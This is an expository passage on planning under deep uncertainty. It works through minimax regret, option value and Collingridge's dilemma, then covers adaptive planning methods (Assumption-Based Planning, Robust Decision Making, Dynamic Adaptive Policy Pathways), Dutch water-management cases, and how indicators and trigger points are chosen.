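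A known weakness of the rule is that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes relying on sandbags, which would cost 15 if the sea rises slowly and 300 if it rises fast. Their largest regret is 200, so the rule rejects them. But they are now the best choice for a slow rise, which increases every wall's regret in that future by 45. The largest regret becomes 55 for the wide base and 50 for the low wall, so the rule now selects the low wall, even though neither wall's costs have changed. People who use the rule should therefore agree first on which options are serious, then check whether the answer changes if they add or remove one.

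### An option and its warning

So far we have assumed that the town always learns in time how fast the sea will rise. Now suppose it sometimes misses the warning of a fast rise and doesn't raise the wall. Flood damage and emergency repairs then cost 200, instead of the 45 for raising the wall on time. If the town misses a share *m* of such warnings, the expected cost of the wide base in the fast future is 115 + 155*m*, and its regret is 15 + 155*m*. When *m* is above about 16 percent, this regret exceeds 40, the largest regret of the high wall. The high wall is then the better choice by this measure, because it works even if nobody is monitoring the sea.

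A town that compares expected costs may need a better warning than this. If the probability of a fast rise is one half, the wide base is no longer cheaper on average than the high wall once the warning misses about 10 percent of fast rises.

The case for the wide base still depends on a probability, the miss rate, so the town needs some grounds for trusting its warning. If it has no idea how reliable the warning will be, it could treat a fast rise with a missed warning as a third future. The wide base would cost 270 in that future, with a regret of 170 compared with the high wall, and a town using minimax regret would choose the high wall.

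An option is worth only as much as the warning that shows when to use it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, proved a related result for the land problem, that the option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. So a town that has paid for a wide base should also pay for tide gauges, someone to read them, and a procedure for acting on the readings. It may have to accept some false alarms to miss fewer real threats.

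### Holding costs and decay

The wide base may cost the town more than 10, because the town may need to keep a strip of land behind the wall free of buildings so that it can raise the wall later. Suppose this costs 1 a year in lost rent for thirty years. At an interest rate of 3 percent, the present value of the lost rent is about 20, which brings the total cost with the wide base to about 90 if the sea rises slowly and 135 if it rises fast.

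Average cost and minimax regret now favour different walls. At every probability of a fast rise, either the low wall or the high wall costs less on average than the wide base. But the largest regret of the wide base is about 35, still below the 40 and 50 of the other two walls, so minimax regret still favours it. A town that follows minimax regret here pays more on average to limit embarrassment in hindsight. That may be worth something to officials who must answer to both sides, but they should know how much it adds to the average cost.

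Options can also lose value over time. If the town lets people build on the strip, raising the wall will mean buying and demolishing their houses. Once the cost of raising it goes above 70, the high wall again has the lower regret. Even if nobody builds there, the option can lose value if the engineers who understand the foundations retire or a new law makes the permit harder to get. The town may not notice until it tries to use the option. Planners of London's flood defences have had to address this problem by protecting land they may need decades later.

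### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Delay can close options, although people often use option value as an argument for it. While the town studies the sea level, people may build houses on the land needed for the wide base, and the town would then lose the choice it was waiting to make.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, described two irreversibilities with opposite implications for when to act. A rule that makes power stations install equipment to clean their smoke imposes costs that nobody can recover, which is a reason to wait. But pollution may stay in the air or water for decades, and damage to forests and lakes may be permanent, which is a reason to act early. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects, so it may favour acting too soon or too late, depending on which is stronger.

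Pindyck later gave an example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001). A government can spend $2 billion to stop the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years this figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and stay there. About 2 percent of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. On an ordinary calculation, acting now yields a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But the government does $0.087 billion better by waiting ten years and acting only if the damage proves to be high.

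If only 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year, acting now becomes better than waiting, by $0.162 billion. Pindyck attributed this to the damage being harder to undo. That is only part of the explanation, because a pollutant that lasts longer also does more harm in total. The ordinary net benefit of acting now doubles to $1 billion, so the policy would look more attractive even if option value were ignored.

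When Pindyck widened the range of possible damage from $10–30 to $0–40 a ton, keeping the same average, the advantage of waiting grew to $0.506 billion, even though the worst case was now worse. In his model, the government will adopt the policy after ten years anyway if the damage proves high. Waiting saves it the $2 billion only if the damage proves low, so lowering the minimum possible damage makes waiting more valuable. Pindyck called this a "good news principle".

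The principle depends on how he modelled the harm. Damage in the example rises in proportion to the amount of pollutant, so ten more years of emissions add a predictable amount of damage. If those ten years could push an ice sheet past the point where it collapses, acting in year ten would be too late, and the worst case would matter a great deal.

Other models do not settle which effect is usually stronger. Pindyck recounted a 1992 result by the economist Charles Kolstad for a pollutant that never goes away. The prospect of learning quickly is a reason to emit less at the start if the costs of cutting emissions are fully recoverable, but it can be a reason to emit either less or more if some are not. The economist Charles Sims noted that unrecoverable policy costs often have more influence than irreversible damage, and set out to test this for a tipping point that society can still avoid.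 *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised. That case can still fail when people strongly dislike uneven consumption over time, since they may then be unwilling to give up much today for flexibility later.

Acting early can keep an option open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should pay for the ability to prevent it later. For example, a government unsure about a pollutant could fund a substitute and a monitoring network before deciding on a ban. These steps cost far less than the ban, and without them the government might have neither the evidence nor the means to act in ten years.

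### Collingridge's dilemma

Technology is a hard case because people often learn about a technology's harm only once it has become expensive to change, a problem Collingridge called the "dilemma of control."

Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts that in 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time these problems were obvious, other technologies had grown up around the car, and changing one meant changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later law review article, explains that early study offers only limited help because many effects appear only after people have put a technology into products, used it on a large scale and built it into daily life.

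In terms of the two-period formula, waiting brings information but also makes the later choice more expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, so he advised people to keep change cheap by preferring decisions that are easy to correct. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and it does little damage before they can correct it. Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, he preferred projects with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail.

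In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge thought made a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in technologies including nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

Collingridge also explained why planners so often choose inflexible systems. Energy planners fear shortages, so they forecast demand on the high side and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast look correct. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". Planners underestimate the value of flexibility because they never see what demand would have been if they had built less.

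Croy objected that nobody can judge the price of flexibility without making predictions. Collingridge admitted that flexible systems are usually expensive. A developer cannot spend everything on detecting and correcting errors, and to decide how much to spend, she needs some idea of how serious the errors will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy added that every decision closes some options and opens others, so it makes no sense simply to maximise their number. People want more options that will prove useful, and they cannot tell which those are if they know nothing about the future.

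Collingridge had already answered that people can judge flexibility by looking at the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. This is partly true. An engineer can see that a wall on a wide base is easier to raise, whatever the sea does. But she cannot tell whether the base is worth 10 without some idea of what a flood would cost. The sea-wall table needed no probability for a fast rise, but it did need the cost of each wall in each future. Croy is right that some prediction is unavoidable, but a rough one may be enough, as it was for the two officials who disagreed about the sea.

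Croy proposed a more modest rule. When people know very little about a technology, they should develop several versions and make sure at least some are easy to correct. As they learn more, they can concentrate on the best ones. This costs less than making everything flexible and still leaves something to fall back on.

### When commitment does better

Sometimes the flexible choice is too expensive. If the chance of a fast rise is above 0.67, the town should build the high wall at once. Croy cited the race to the moon and the search for an AIDS treatment as cases where time pressure could justify a less flexible approach.

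Some projects also cannot be tried on a small scale first. The rail tunnel under the English Channel had every one of Collingridge's marks of inflexibility, and it could not carry passengers until it was complete. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, use it to show the danger of ignoring uncertainty. Most forecasters did not allow for competition from cheap airlines or for ferry operators changing their prices. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still had fewer passengers than they had predicted, with devastating consequences for the project. Its backers could still have delayed construction or tested the plan against lower traffic.

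Flexibility can also weaken a policy by changing how other people behave. Pindyck considered a government that might reverse its pollution rules after ten years. Firms and consumers who know this would probably delay some of their own investments until they learn whether the rules will last, so the government keeps its option but gets less pollution control than it wanted. If it commits to the rules, firms have more reason to replace their equipment, but the government will find it harder to change them if they turn out to be wrong. One compromise is to announce in advance what would trigger a change. Firms can then plan for the risk, and the government can still correct a mistake.

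## How is a portfolio of policy levers put together?

Unlike the town that compared three sea walls, most planners don't know their options or the futures that matter when they start. They have a policy in force, or a proposal that somebody favours, and they need to find out how it could fail and which other levers would then help. Three methods offer a procedure for this. Assumption-Based Planning starts from the assumptions behind an existing plan, Robust Decision Making from a computer model, and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways from the point at which each action stops being enough.

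### Assumption-Based Planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army, which wanted to know how it might have to fight thirty years ahead. An earlier attempt had extended current trends, which lose their value as a guide over such a long period. The collapse of the Soviet empire then made even short-term military plans uncertain. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, described five steps for testing a plan that already exists:

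1. List the important assumptions, meaning claims about the future that would force a significant change of plan if they proved false.
2. Find the assumptions that some plausible event could break within the planning period.
3. Choose indicators that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Define shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption holds.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

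In the second step, planners should ask what could happen, without trying to guess what will. For example, the Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran the continent, European governments asked the troops to leave, American voters demanded a withdrawal, or the threat disappeared. The threat did disappear, although planners would not have ranked that as the most plausible of the four.

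To find changes that ordinary forecasts would miss, the team asked 16 experts at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years. They knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. Before guessing the Army's new role, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions. Their questions showed what they thought might change. They asked, for example, whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman and whether the Army had taken on more work at home.

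The team then built an imaginary world around each of four broken assumptions, and participants in a three-day workshop considered what the Army should do in each world. In one, other countries had learned to defeat American long-range weapons. The main shaping action was clearly to spend enough on research to keep the weapons effective. Participants had more trouble with a world in which the United Nations had taken over peacekeeping, because the Army controlled little of what might bring that about.

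Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the difference between shaping and hedging with the example of a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour in advance about borrowing hers is a hedging action because it helps if the car breaks down anyway.

No organisation can take every such action at once, so Dewar and colleagues proposed a test of what can wait. If planners expect a warning before the assumption fails, they can wait, provided the warning will leave time for the action to take effect. If they expect no warning, they can wait only if the action would still help after the failure. Otherwise they should consider acting now. The couple's credit line fails this test, so they should arrange it now.

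This method needs no computer model, and its most useful product may be the list of assumptions. Dewar recalled telling a manufacturing company's head of planning in 2000 that the firm's plans seemed to depend on the economic boom continuing. The man was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the firm had finished considering it. The example shows that an outsider can notice an assumption that insiders have stopped seeing, but not that the firm benefited. The five steps produce actions for each failure separately, and planners still don't know how well those actions would work together.

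### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert, David Groves and others at RAND used computers to test whole policies against a very large number of futures. They looked for policies that do acceptably in as many of these futures as possible, even if another policy would do better in some of them. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, an article about problems that people cannot agree how to define, sets out the method in four steps. An invented example can illustrate them.

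Suppose a city takes its water from one river and plans to build a larger reservoir.

The analysts first agree with the people involved on how the water system works, what is uncertain, which levers the city has and which results matter. They then run the reservoir plan through a model 10,000 times, each time with a different combination of population growth, rainfall, costs and other unknowns. The city does not have enough water in 2,000 of these runs.

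The next step is scenario discovery, in which a program searches for a simple description of the failures. Suppose it finds that most of them occur when demand grows by more than 25 percent and summer river flow falls by more than 15 percent. Of the 1,800 runs that meet both conditions, 1,500 (83 percent) fail, and these account for 75 percent of all the failures.

To address this weakness, the city adds a wastewater recycling plant, which depends much less on the river, and the analysts test the new policy in the same futures. Perhaps the failures fall to 700, most of them in futures where the plant opens years late. Finally, the analysts compare the policies on cost, reliability and other results, sometimes using regret as a measure. The city can then accept the remaining weakness or change the policy and test it again.

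The analysts chose the runs to cover a wide range of possibilities, not to match how likely each one is, so the 2,000 failures do not mean that the reservoir has a 20 percent chance of failing. The city learns from the runs which disagreements affect its choice. Two officials with different forecasts need only discuss whether the combination of fast growth and low river flow is plausible enough to justify paying for the recycling plant.

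Analysts have applied the method to water, flood risk, energy and economic policy. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes how it was used to find a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies for reducing greenhouse gas emissions. In a later version, a computer program first searches for promising policies that make different trade-offs between the city's goals, so the analysis is not limited to policies people propose.

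The method is less useful for timing. It can show that the city needs both a reservoir and a recycling plant, but gives little guidance on which to build first or whether building one would rule out something the city may need later.

### Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) focused on the order of actions. They combined the method from Walker's airport example with a way of mapping how one action can follow another.

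Planners using this approach first ask under what conditions an action will stop meeting its goal, and then when those conditions might arrive. Suppose a sea wall is high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, the wall will be high enough for a hundred years, and if it rises by 10 millimetres a year, for fifty. When scientists revise their forecasts, the wall's limit stays the same and only the date changes. Haasnoot and her colleagues called this date the action's "sell-by date", and thought it only needed to be roughly right.

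Planners first define success in measurable terms. They estimate when the present policy, and every other action they can think of, would fall short of that definition in each scenario, and they discard the ineffective actions. They then work out which of the remaining actions could take over when another falls short. The result is a map like that of an underground railway, with actions as lines and the points where planners can switch between them as stations.

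In the paper's simplest map, the current policy fails after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D would last for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B would last only about five more years. Action C would last the century in every scenario but one, so choosing it risks another switch later. All routes on a map meet the minimum standard, but their costs and side effects differ. Planners choose a few they prefer and decide what to do now to keep them open.

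### The Rhine delta

Haasnoot and her colleagues tested the method on the IJsselmeer, a large freshwater lake in the Netherlands that a dam separates from the Wadden Sea. Much of the country draws water from it and the neighbouring Markermeer in dry periods. The plan would succeed if, for the next hundred years, there were no floods, water shortages came no more than about once in ten years, and nature was not harmed.

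The scenarios differed widely. Summer rainfall might rise by 2.8 percent or fall by 19 percent, and the sea might rise by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100. The population, then 16 million, might fall to 12 million or grow to 24 million. The team considered two actions against flooding and ten to secure fresh water:

| Action | Enough until | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Against flooding** | | |
| Raise the lake and its dikes as the sea rises | after 2100 | large |
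| Keep the lake level and install large pumps | 2100 | moderate |
| **For fresh water** | | |
| Let the lake level vary more under the current plan | 2030–2040 | little or none |
| Send more Rhine water to the lake in droughts | 2040 | little or none |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m | 2050–2060 | little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | some |
| Let the lake fall by 0.6 m in dry periods | 2060–2070 | some |
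| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | some |
| Let the lake fall by 0.8 m and adapt the infrastructure | 2100 | moderate |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring | after 2100 | moderate |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 | moderate |
| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | after 2100 | some |

Some actions rule out others. If the government chose pumps to prevent flooding, it would keep the lake at its present level and could not use any of the three actions that store water by raising the lake. The lasting solutions would then be to let the lake fall lower in dry periods, grow different crops or farm less land. Sending more Rhine water to the lake would leave less for the river's western branches, where the flow of fresh water holds back salt from the sea.

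The team removed other routes because they made little sense. The largest actions did not need to come first, since they might prove unnecessary and would still be available later. The government would also have less reason to change the country's crops once it had paid for a much higher or lower lake. The remaining routes begin with cheap improvements and later divide towards either more storage or lower demand.

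The team sketched the routes that three kinds of people might prefer. People who trust government to control nature would manage the lake level. Those who put the environment and equality first would adapt farming to the available water. Those who trust markets and technology would rely on efficiency and new crops. All three could accept more efficient water use as a first step, much as Lindblom's negotiators could agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose.

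For the near term, the paper recommended a more flexible lake level and more efficient water use in the regions. The lake would not need to be raised substantially before about 2080, but planning rules should prevent building that would obstruct this later. The government could also fund research on hardier crops. When sluices and dams needed maintenance, engineers could adapt them to a higher or lower lake. The public might also be more willing to support a large project in a dry year.

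The estimated dates are less reliable than the recommended steps. No model of the delta was fast enough to test all the routes, so the team used expert judgement and earlier studies, and assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady rate. They presented the case as an illustration. They first estimated that the current plan would last about thirty years. Newer model results suggested about fifty, if the country accepted a shortage once in ten years. The recommended steps still look sensible because they are cheap and useful whether the plan lasts thirty years or fifty. If the government had built higher dikes in time for the earlier date, it would have spent the money about twenty years too soon.

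### Kinds of action

The IJsselmeer plan includes all the main kinds of action in a portfolio:

- A *low-regret action* costs little compared with the best choice, whichever future comes. More efficient water use in the regions helps even if the climate changes only slightly.
- A *hedging action* limits the harm if an assumption fails. Planning rules that keep the shore free of unsuitable buildings protect the country in case the present lake turns out to be too small.
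- A *shaping action* makes a better future more likely. A subsidy for drought-tolerant crops would reduce the amount of water that farmers need.
- An action *held in reserve* is one that planners prepare but do not yet take, such as raising the lake by 1.1 metres.

Authors use these terms differently. In *Adapt or Perish*, Walker (2015) used "hedging" only for uncertain problems and "mitigating" for likely ones, such as the noise protests in his airport example. He also included actions that take advantage of good news, which planners focused on threats can easily forget.

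Whether an action is a hedge or a low-regret action depends on the futures that planners have considered. Research on hardier crops is a hedge if nobody knows whether they will be needed, but a low-regret action if farmers would profit from them anyway. Planners should also check both the budget and the staff time an action requires before calling it low-regret, because even an inexpensive measure can take up staff who could have prepared something more useful.

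### Making a lever usable

An action in a plan may be impossible to take when the time comes. Raising the water level of the IJsselmeer would flood shallow water that birds and other species depend on, which could breach European rules on water and habitats. The government would probably need to create new shallows and islands first. Until it has settled this, it can't count on raising the lake as a policy lever.

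Walker advised planners to carry out studies, engineering design, and political and financial planning in advance, and keep the results for when they are needed. In practice, a lever is ready when its owner can answer five questions:

- *Legal authority:* Who may order the action, under which law, and could a court stop it?
- *Money:* Is there a budget, or a rule that releases funds quickly?
- *Staff:* Who will do the work, and what will they stop doing?
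- *Procedure:* When did those people last rehearse it, and what went wrong?
- *Lead time:* How long is it, and has anybody checked the estimate?

Funding can also have a long lead time. When Dewar and his colleagues worked with the Army, its planners could not affect the next two years' budgets, so even an urgent action might have to wait unless someone moved money from another purpose.

The lead time also determines how long a decision can wait. Suppose the current plan will last until at least 2050, and a higher lake needs fifteen years: four for permits, three for design and eight for construction. The government must then decide by 2035. If it completes the permits and design in advance, it can wait until 2042 and decide with seven more years of evidence. This is often the best reason to pay for preparation, provided that the permits do not expire and somebody keeps the design up to date.

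Rehearsing a policy lever can reveal problems that are hard to see in a written plan, but actions that exist only in a report have usually not been rehearsed. A rehearsal may show, for example, that two agencies each expect the other to give the order, or that the staffing plans for three different levers rely on the same engineers.

### Levers that fail together

A portfolio with many levers may still protect against very few futures if the levers work in the same ones. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures, and the planners can add only two levers. Lever A would prevent failure in 120 of these futures, lever B in 110 and lever C in 50. A and B rank highest individually, but if both work in the same 100 futures, together they prevent only 130 failures. A and C together prevent 170 if C works only in futures where A does not.

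All three actions that raise the water level in the IJsselmeer depend on having enough water to fill the lake, and in some springs the river may not carry enough. In such a year, another way to store water would add little, but crops that need less water would still help.

Levers can also share a weakness outside the physical system. A government may have a food reserve, a wage subsidy and a building programme ready for different emergencies, but if all three need new borrowing, a debt crisis could disable them together. They could also fail together if they all depend on one overworked agency or one contested law. Planners can check for shared weaknesses by listing what each lever needs and looking for repeated items.

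Duplication is sometimes worth paying for, because a second pump can keep working when the first breaks down. It gives no protection against a power cut, though, if both pumps are on the same power line.

### What users and developers have found

Most assessments of these methods come from people who helped develop them. What they report about the difficulties is more convincing than what they report about the benefits, since developers have little reason to exaggerate the difficulties. Dewar complained that his presentation was the only one at a 1995 meeting on planning methods to discuss weaknesses.

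Assumption-Based Planning doesn't need a computer model, but it can produce more assumptions and possible failures than a team can examine, and Dewar and his colleagues found hedging actions the most laborious part. The computer-based methods need a model that is simple enough to run many times but accurate enough to trust. Once analysts have built it, changing their description of the problem can take a lot of work. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* notes that users of Robust Decision Making therefore often recommend models that the parties already accept. This reduces disagreement but may preserve an error that all the parties share.

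Both computer-based methods require substantial agreement about what the system includes and which results matter, but deep uncertainty can consist of disagreement on these points. Officials may also prefer vague goals, and without a measurable goal nobody can tell when an action is no longer enough. Haasnoot and colleagues suggested trying several versions of the target to show officials how much the target matters.

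A 2015 evaluation of scenario discovery found that it summarised large numbers of simulations in a form people could easily understand. Dutch policymakers found the pathways map and the trigger points especially useful, although the whole procedure was more complicated than a traditional study. The map works best with one main goal. It becomes harder to draw when pathways in several regions affect one another, as in the Dutch national programme.

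Governments have adopted the methods to some extent. According to Dewar, planners had used his method in all four main American armed services, at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and businesses of many sizes. The Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, included the IJsselmeer case in its guide for planners. Walker called adaptive planning the cornerstone of the Dutch approach to climate and water, and reported that New York, Bangladesh and Vietnam were using it to develop strategies.

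This is evidence of interest, and in the Dutch case of influence on national policy, but it is much weaker evidence of better outcomes. Dewar and his colleagues proposed judging a planning method by whether planners find it useful, but planners may find a method useful because it impresses their superiors or ends an argument. In the Netherlands, the sell-by dates were decades away when these assessments appeared, so nobody could yet tell whether the government would switch to the next action in time.

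### Surprises outside the model

A computer can vary only what somebody has put into the model. If analysts leave out a war, a new technology or a change in what people want, none of their simulations will include it, even if they run 10,000. The large number may also make officials overconfident, because it looks as though the analysts have considered everything.

The developers accept part of this objection. Dewar wrote that planners cannot hope to identify every way a plan could fail, and his book's subtitle mentions only reducing "avoidable surprises". Many surprises are avoidable because someone inside or outside the organisation could have pointed out the weak assumption. A longer list of assumptions and a few outside readers may do more to prevent these than additional simulations.

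Another response is to use several models built on rival explanations. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* cites a study of homegrown terrorism that tested policies on three models, each with a different account of why terrorists emerge. A policy that works in all three is safer than one that depends on a single theory. This approach deals well with known disagreements between experts, but it cannot help with a cause none of them has thought of.

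Walker's method includes reassessment, in which planners stop following the prepared responses and think again because an event has invalidated the plan's goals or basic assumptions. He argued that their earlier work on goals, options and likely effects would speed up the new plan, which is close to Eisenhower's claim about planning. Reassessment depends on somebody recognising quickly that the old plan no longer applies.

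## How are indicators and trigger points chosen?

A portfolio of levers is useful only if someone notices when to use them. Planners can use the simulations that expose a plan's weaknesses to choose what to watch. The invented city with one river, for example, should track water demand and summer flow. In *Using Robust Decision Making*, Smits (2024) chose indicators for a wastewater plant at Helensville, New Zealand, where rising seas are making floods more dangerous, from the conditions under which the plant performed poorly in simulations. His analysis left out timing, so it could show which values were dangerous but not how far ahead of them to act.

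### What a good indicator needs

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, proposed criteria for indicators and applied them to the Dutch Delta Programme. In simplified form, a good indicator meets four conditions:

- People can measure it at a cost they will keep paying.
- It moves early enough to leave time for the action.
- It behaves differently in different futures, so it rarely gives a false alarm or misses a real change.
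- It convinces the people who must act on it.

They added that it should fit how the responsible organisations make decisions, and that the people affected should consider the choice of indicators fair.

These conditions often conflict. Flood damage convinces almost everyone, but it comes late and rises when people build more houses near the water. Global sea level is further from a minister's daily concerns, but it varies less from year to year than the level at the Dutch coast, so a change in the trend shows up sooner. Indicators of outside conditions generally give earlier warnings but are less persuasive than indicators of how well the policy is working. Haasnoot and her colleagues therefore recommended using both.

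Planners can sometimes track a related measure that changes more noticeably than a rare event. Extreme river floods are so rare that it may take decades to tell whether they have become more common. The average summer flow reveals a change sooner, and in one Dutch climate scenario lower summer flows go together with higher winter peaks. The barriers that protect the Rotterdam area from storm surges seldom close, so the Dutch list of indicators also includes the more frequent alarms for closing them. A substitute is useful only to the extent that it changes along with the rare event. If winter floods grew worse while summer flows stayed the same, officials watching the summer average would miss the change.

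### From lead time to trigger point

Suppose a town's defences are sufficient until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres. Detecting the change and building higher defences takes 25 years. If the sea rises by 8 millimetres a year, it will rise another 20 centimetres in that time, so the decision is due at 40 centimetres. If it rises by 15 millimetres a year, it will rise another 37.5 centimetres, and the decision is due at 22.5. The general rule is:

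trigger point = limit of the defences − (rate of rise × years needed)

A town that set its trigger point at 40 centimetres and then faced the faster rise would reach the limit in a little over 13 years and lack adequate protection for almost 12 more. A town that chose 22.5 centimetres and faced the slower rise would finish its new defences about 22 years before it needed them.

The town must therefore watch the rate of rise as well as the level. It can divide the remaining centimetres by the current rate and decide when the result falls to 25 years. But the rate is harder to measure than the level, and it may change while the work is under way. If the sea is rising by 8 millimetres a year and the rate increases by 0.3 millimetres each year, the decision is due at about 31 centimetres, not 40. So the method still requires a forecast, though only for the next 25 years.

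If the town completes its permits and designs in advance and so needs only 15 years, the forecast matters less:

| Rate of rise | Decision due if the town needs 25 years | Decision due if it needs 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm a year | 40 cm | 48 cm |
| 15 mm a year | 22.5 cm | 37.5 cm |

The gap between the two trigger points shrinks from 17.5 to 10.5 centimetres, so an error about the rate does less harm.

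### False alarms and missed warnings

Suppose the town's indicator sounds an alarm in 90 percent of futures in which the sea rises fast and in 10 percent of futures in which it rises slowly. Beforehand, officials put the chance of a fast rise at 20 percent, so out of 100 futures, 20 have a fast rise and 80 have a slow one. The alarm sounds in 18 of the 20 and in 8 of the 80, so when it sounds, the chance of a fast rise is 18 out of 26, or about 69 percent. If it stays silent, the chance falls to 2 out of 74, or less than 3 percent.

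The 69 percent is lower than many people would expect from an indicator that is right nine times out of ten. Before the alarm, slow futures are four times as likely as fast ones, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. An official who put the chance of a fast rise at 5 percent should raise it only to 32 percent after an alarm, while one who started at 50 percent should raise it to 90 percent.

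Whether to act on the alarm also depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose building too early wastes 40, and building too late costs 60 more than building on time. The town should then build if the chance of a fast rise is above 40 ÷ (40 + 60) = 40 percent, so an alarm that raises the chance to 69 percent is enough to justify building.

If building too late cost only 10 more, the threshold would be 80 percent, and the town should wait for further evidence. If it cost 360 more, the threshold would be 10 percent. The original estimate of 20 percent is above that, so a town without an indicator should build at once, but a town with one could still wait until the alarm went off, provided that would happen early enough.

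Under deep uncertainty, officials may never agree on the starting estimate of 20 percent. But with costs of 40 and 60, anyone whose starting estimate is between about 7 and 86 percent should build if the alarm sounds and wait if it doesn't. As with the wide-based sea wall, officials can act without agreeing on the odds, as long as they accept the indicator's error rates and the costs of the two mistakes.

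A second alarm from an equally good indicator would raise the chance from 69 to about 95 percent, but only if their errors are independent. Two tide gauges on the same coast, for example, may respond to the same run of westerly storms. Haasnoot and her colleagues warned that planners who ignore such connections will be overconfident.

### Signals of a changing Dutch climate

The Delta Programme set up a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy. They began with the decisions in the national plan and the assumptions behind it. They then asked what developments could bring a decision forward or make an assumption false, what measurements would reveal those developments, and whether the measurements would do so in time. Finally, they chose a combination of indicators and recorded the reason for each one and who should collect it.

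To test the timing, researchers generated many artificial weather records. Some followed the present climate, and others followed a severe scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100. For each year, they calculated whether a standard statistical test would detect a difference. Haasnoot and colleagues reported these approximate dates for the severe scenario:

| Indicator | When a signal is likely | Action to consider |
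|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 2018–2035 | none specified |
| Summer rainfall shortage | 2025–2035 | bring in more fresh water |
| Average summer river flow | 2035–2045 | store more water |

The dates for the rainfall shortage cover half of the simulated records, so the signal could come earlier or later than these dates. With less warming, the signals would probably be weaker and come later.

Planners also need to compare the date when a signal is expected with the date when a policy will fail. The first estimates for the IJsselmeer suggested that the current plan would be sufficient only until 2030–2040. In that case, a signal from the river in 2035–2045 could come too late for new storage. If the plan lasts about fifty years, as newer results suggested, there may be enough time.

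The researchers used a 5 percent significance level, which means the test would give a positive result only 5 percent of the time if the climate had not changed. They mistakenly described this as a 95 percent probability that the climate had changed. As in the town's example, that probability also depends on how likely the change was beforehand and how often the test detects a real change. If officials repeat the test every year and act on the first positive result, the overall risk of a false alarm is higher than 5 percent.

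Haasnoot and her colleagues suggested matching the strength of the evidence to the cost of the action. In their example, a signal is strong below the 5 percent level, moderate between 5 and 15 percent, and weak up to 25 percent. A weak signal may be enough to start research or design work, but a large investment usually needs a strong one. They made an exception for works that take 20 to 30 years, because waiting for strong evidence could be more dangerous than acting on weak evidence.

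The system's first warnings, about faster sea-level rise and heavier rainfall, fit this advice. The sea-level warning led to more research but did not change the construction timetable. At that stage, the programme treated a visible trend as a signal and had not set numerical trigger points. This avoided false precision but left officials free to argue later about whether a trend was strong enough to require action.

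### Testing indicators for a dam

Planners can estimate an indicator's error rates before they rely on it. Analysts did this for the Afsluitdijk, the 32-kilometre dam between the IJsselmeer and the sea. The renovated dam is supposed to withstand all but a 1-in-10,000-year event. Around 2050, the government could raise the dam if the danger had grown to 1 in 5,000 years, or remove part of its outer core to create more space for nature if the danger had fallen to 1 in 12,000 years.

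The danger depends on both sea level and the strength of storm surges. The analysts simulated what the nearest gauge would record under present conditions and at the points where the dam would need to change. They then tried different trigger points for each indicator and counted how often each one led to unnecessary work or failed to prompt work that was needed.

The rate of sea-level rise worked very well if only the sea level changed. But it was almost useless for detecting stronger storm surges if the sea kept rising at its present rate. The highest water level of each year, averaged over a long period, was better because it reflects both dangers. With this indicator, a range of trigger points produced few errors of either kind, and the total cost of mistakes was lowest between 2.3 and 2.6 metres.

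The same indicator could not reliably show that the danger had fallen to 1 in 12,000 years. Every trigger point that prevented one kind of error caused too much of the other. Adding records from four neighbouring gauges reduced the risk of error but did not remove it. But the analysts treated the gauges as independent, which probably overstates the improvement.

This kind of test can show that an adaptive plan will not work. If no trigger point keeps both errors acceptably low, planners need a better indicator or a policy that does not depend on one. But like any simulation, the test misses whatever the analysts left out. For the dam, they allowed storm surges to become higher overall but did not allow for a change in how widely surge heights vary.

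### Who monitors, and for whom

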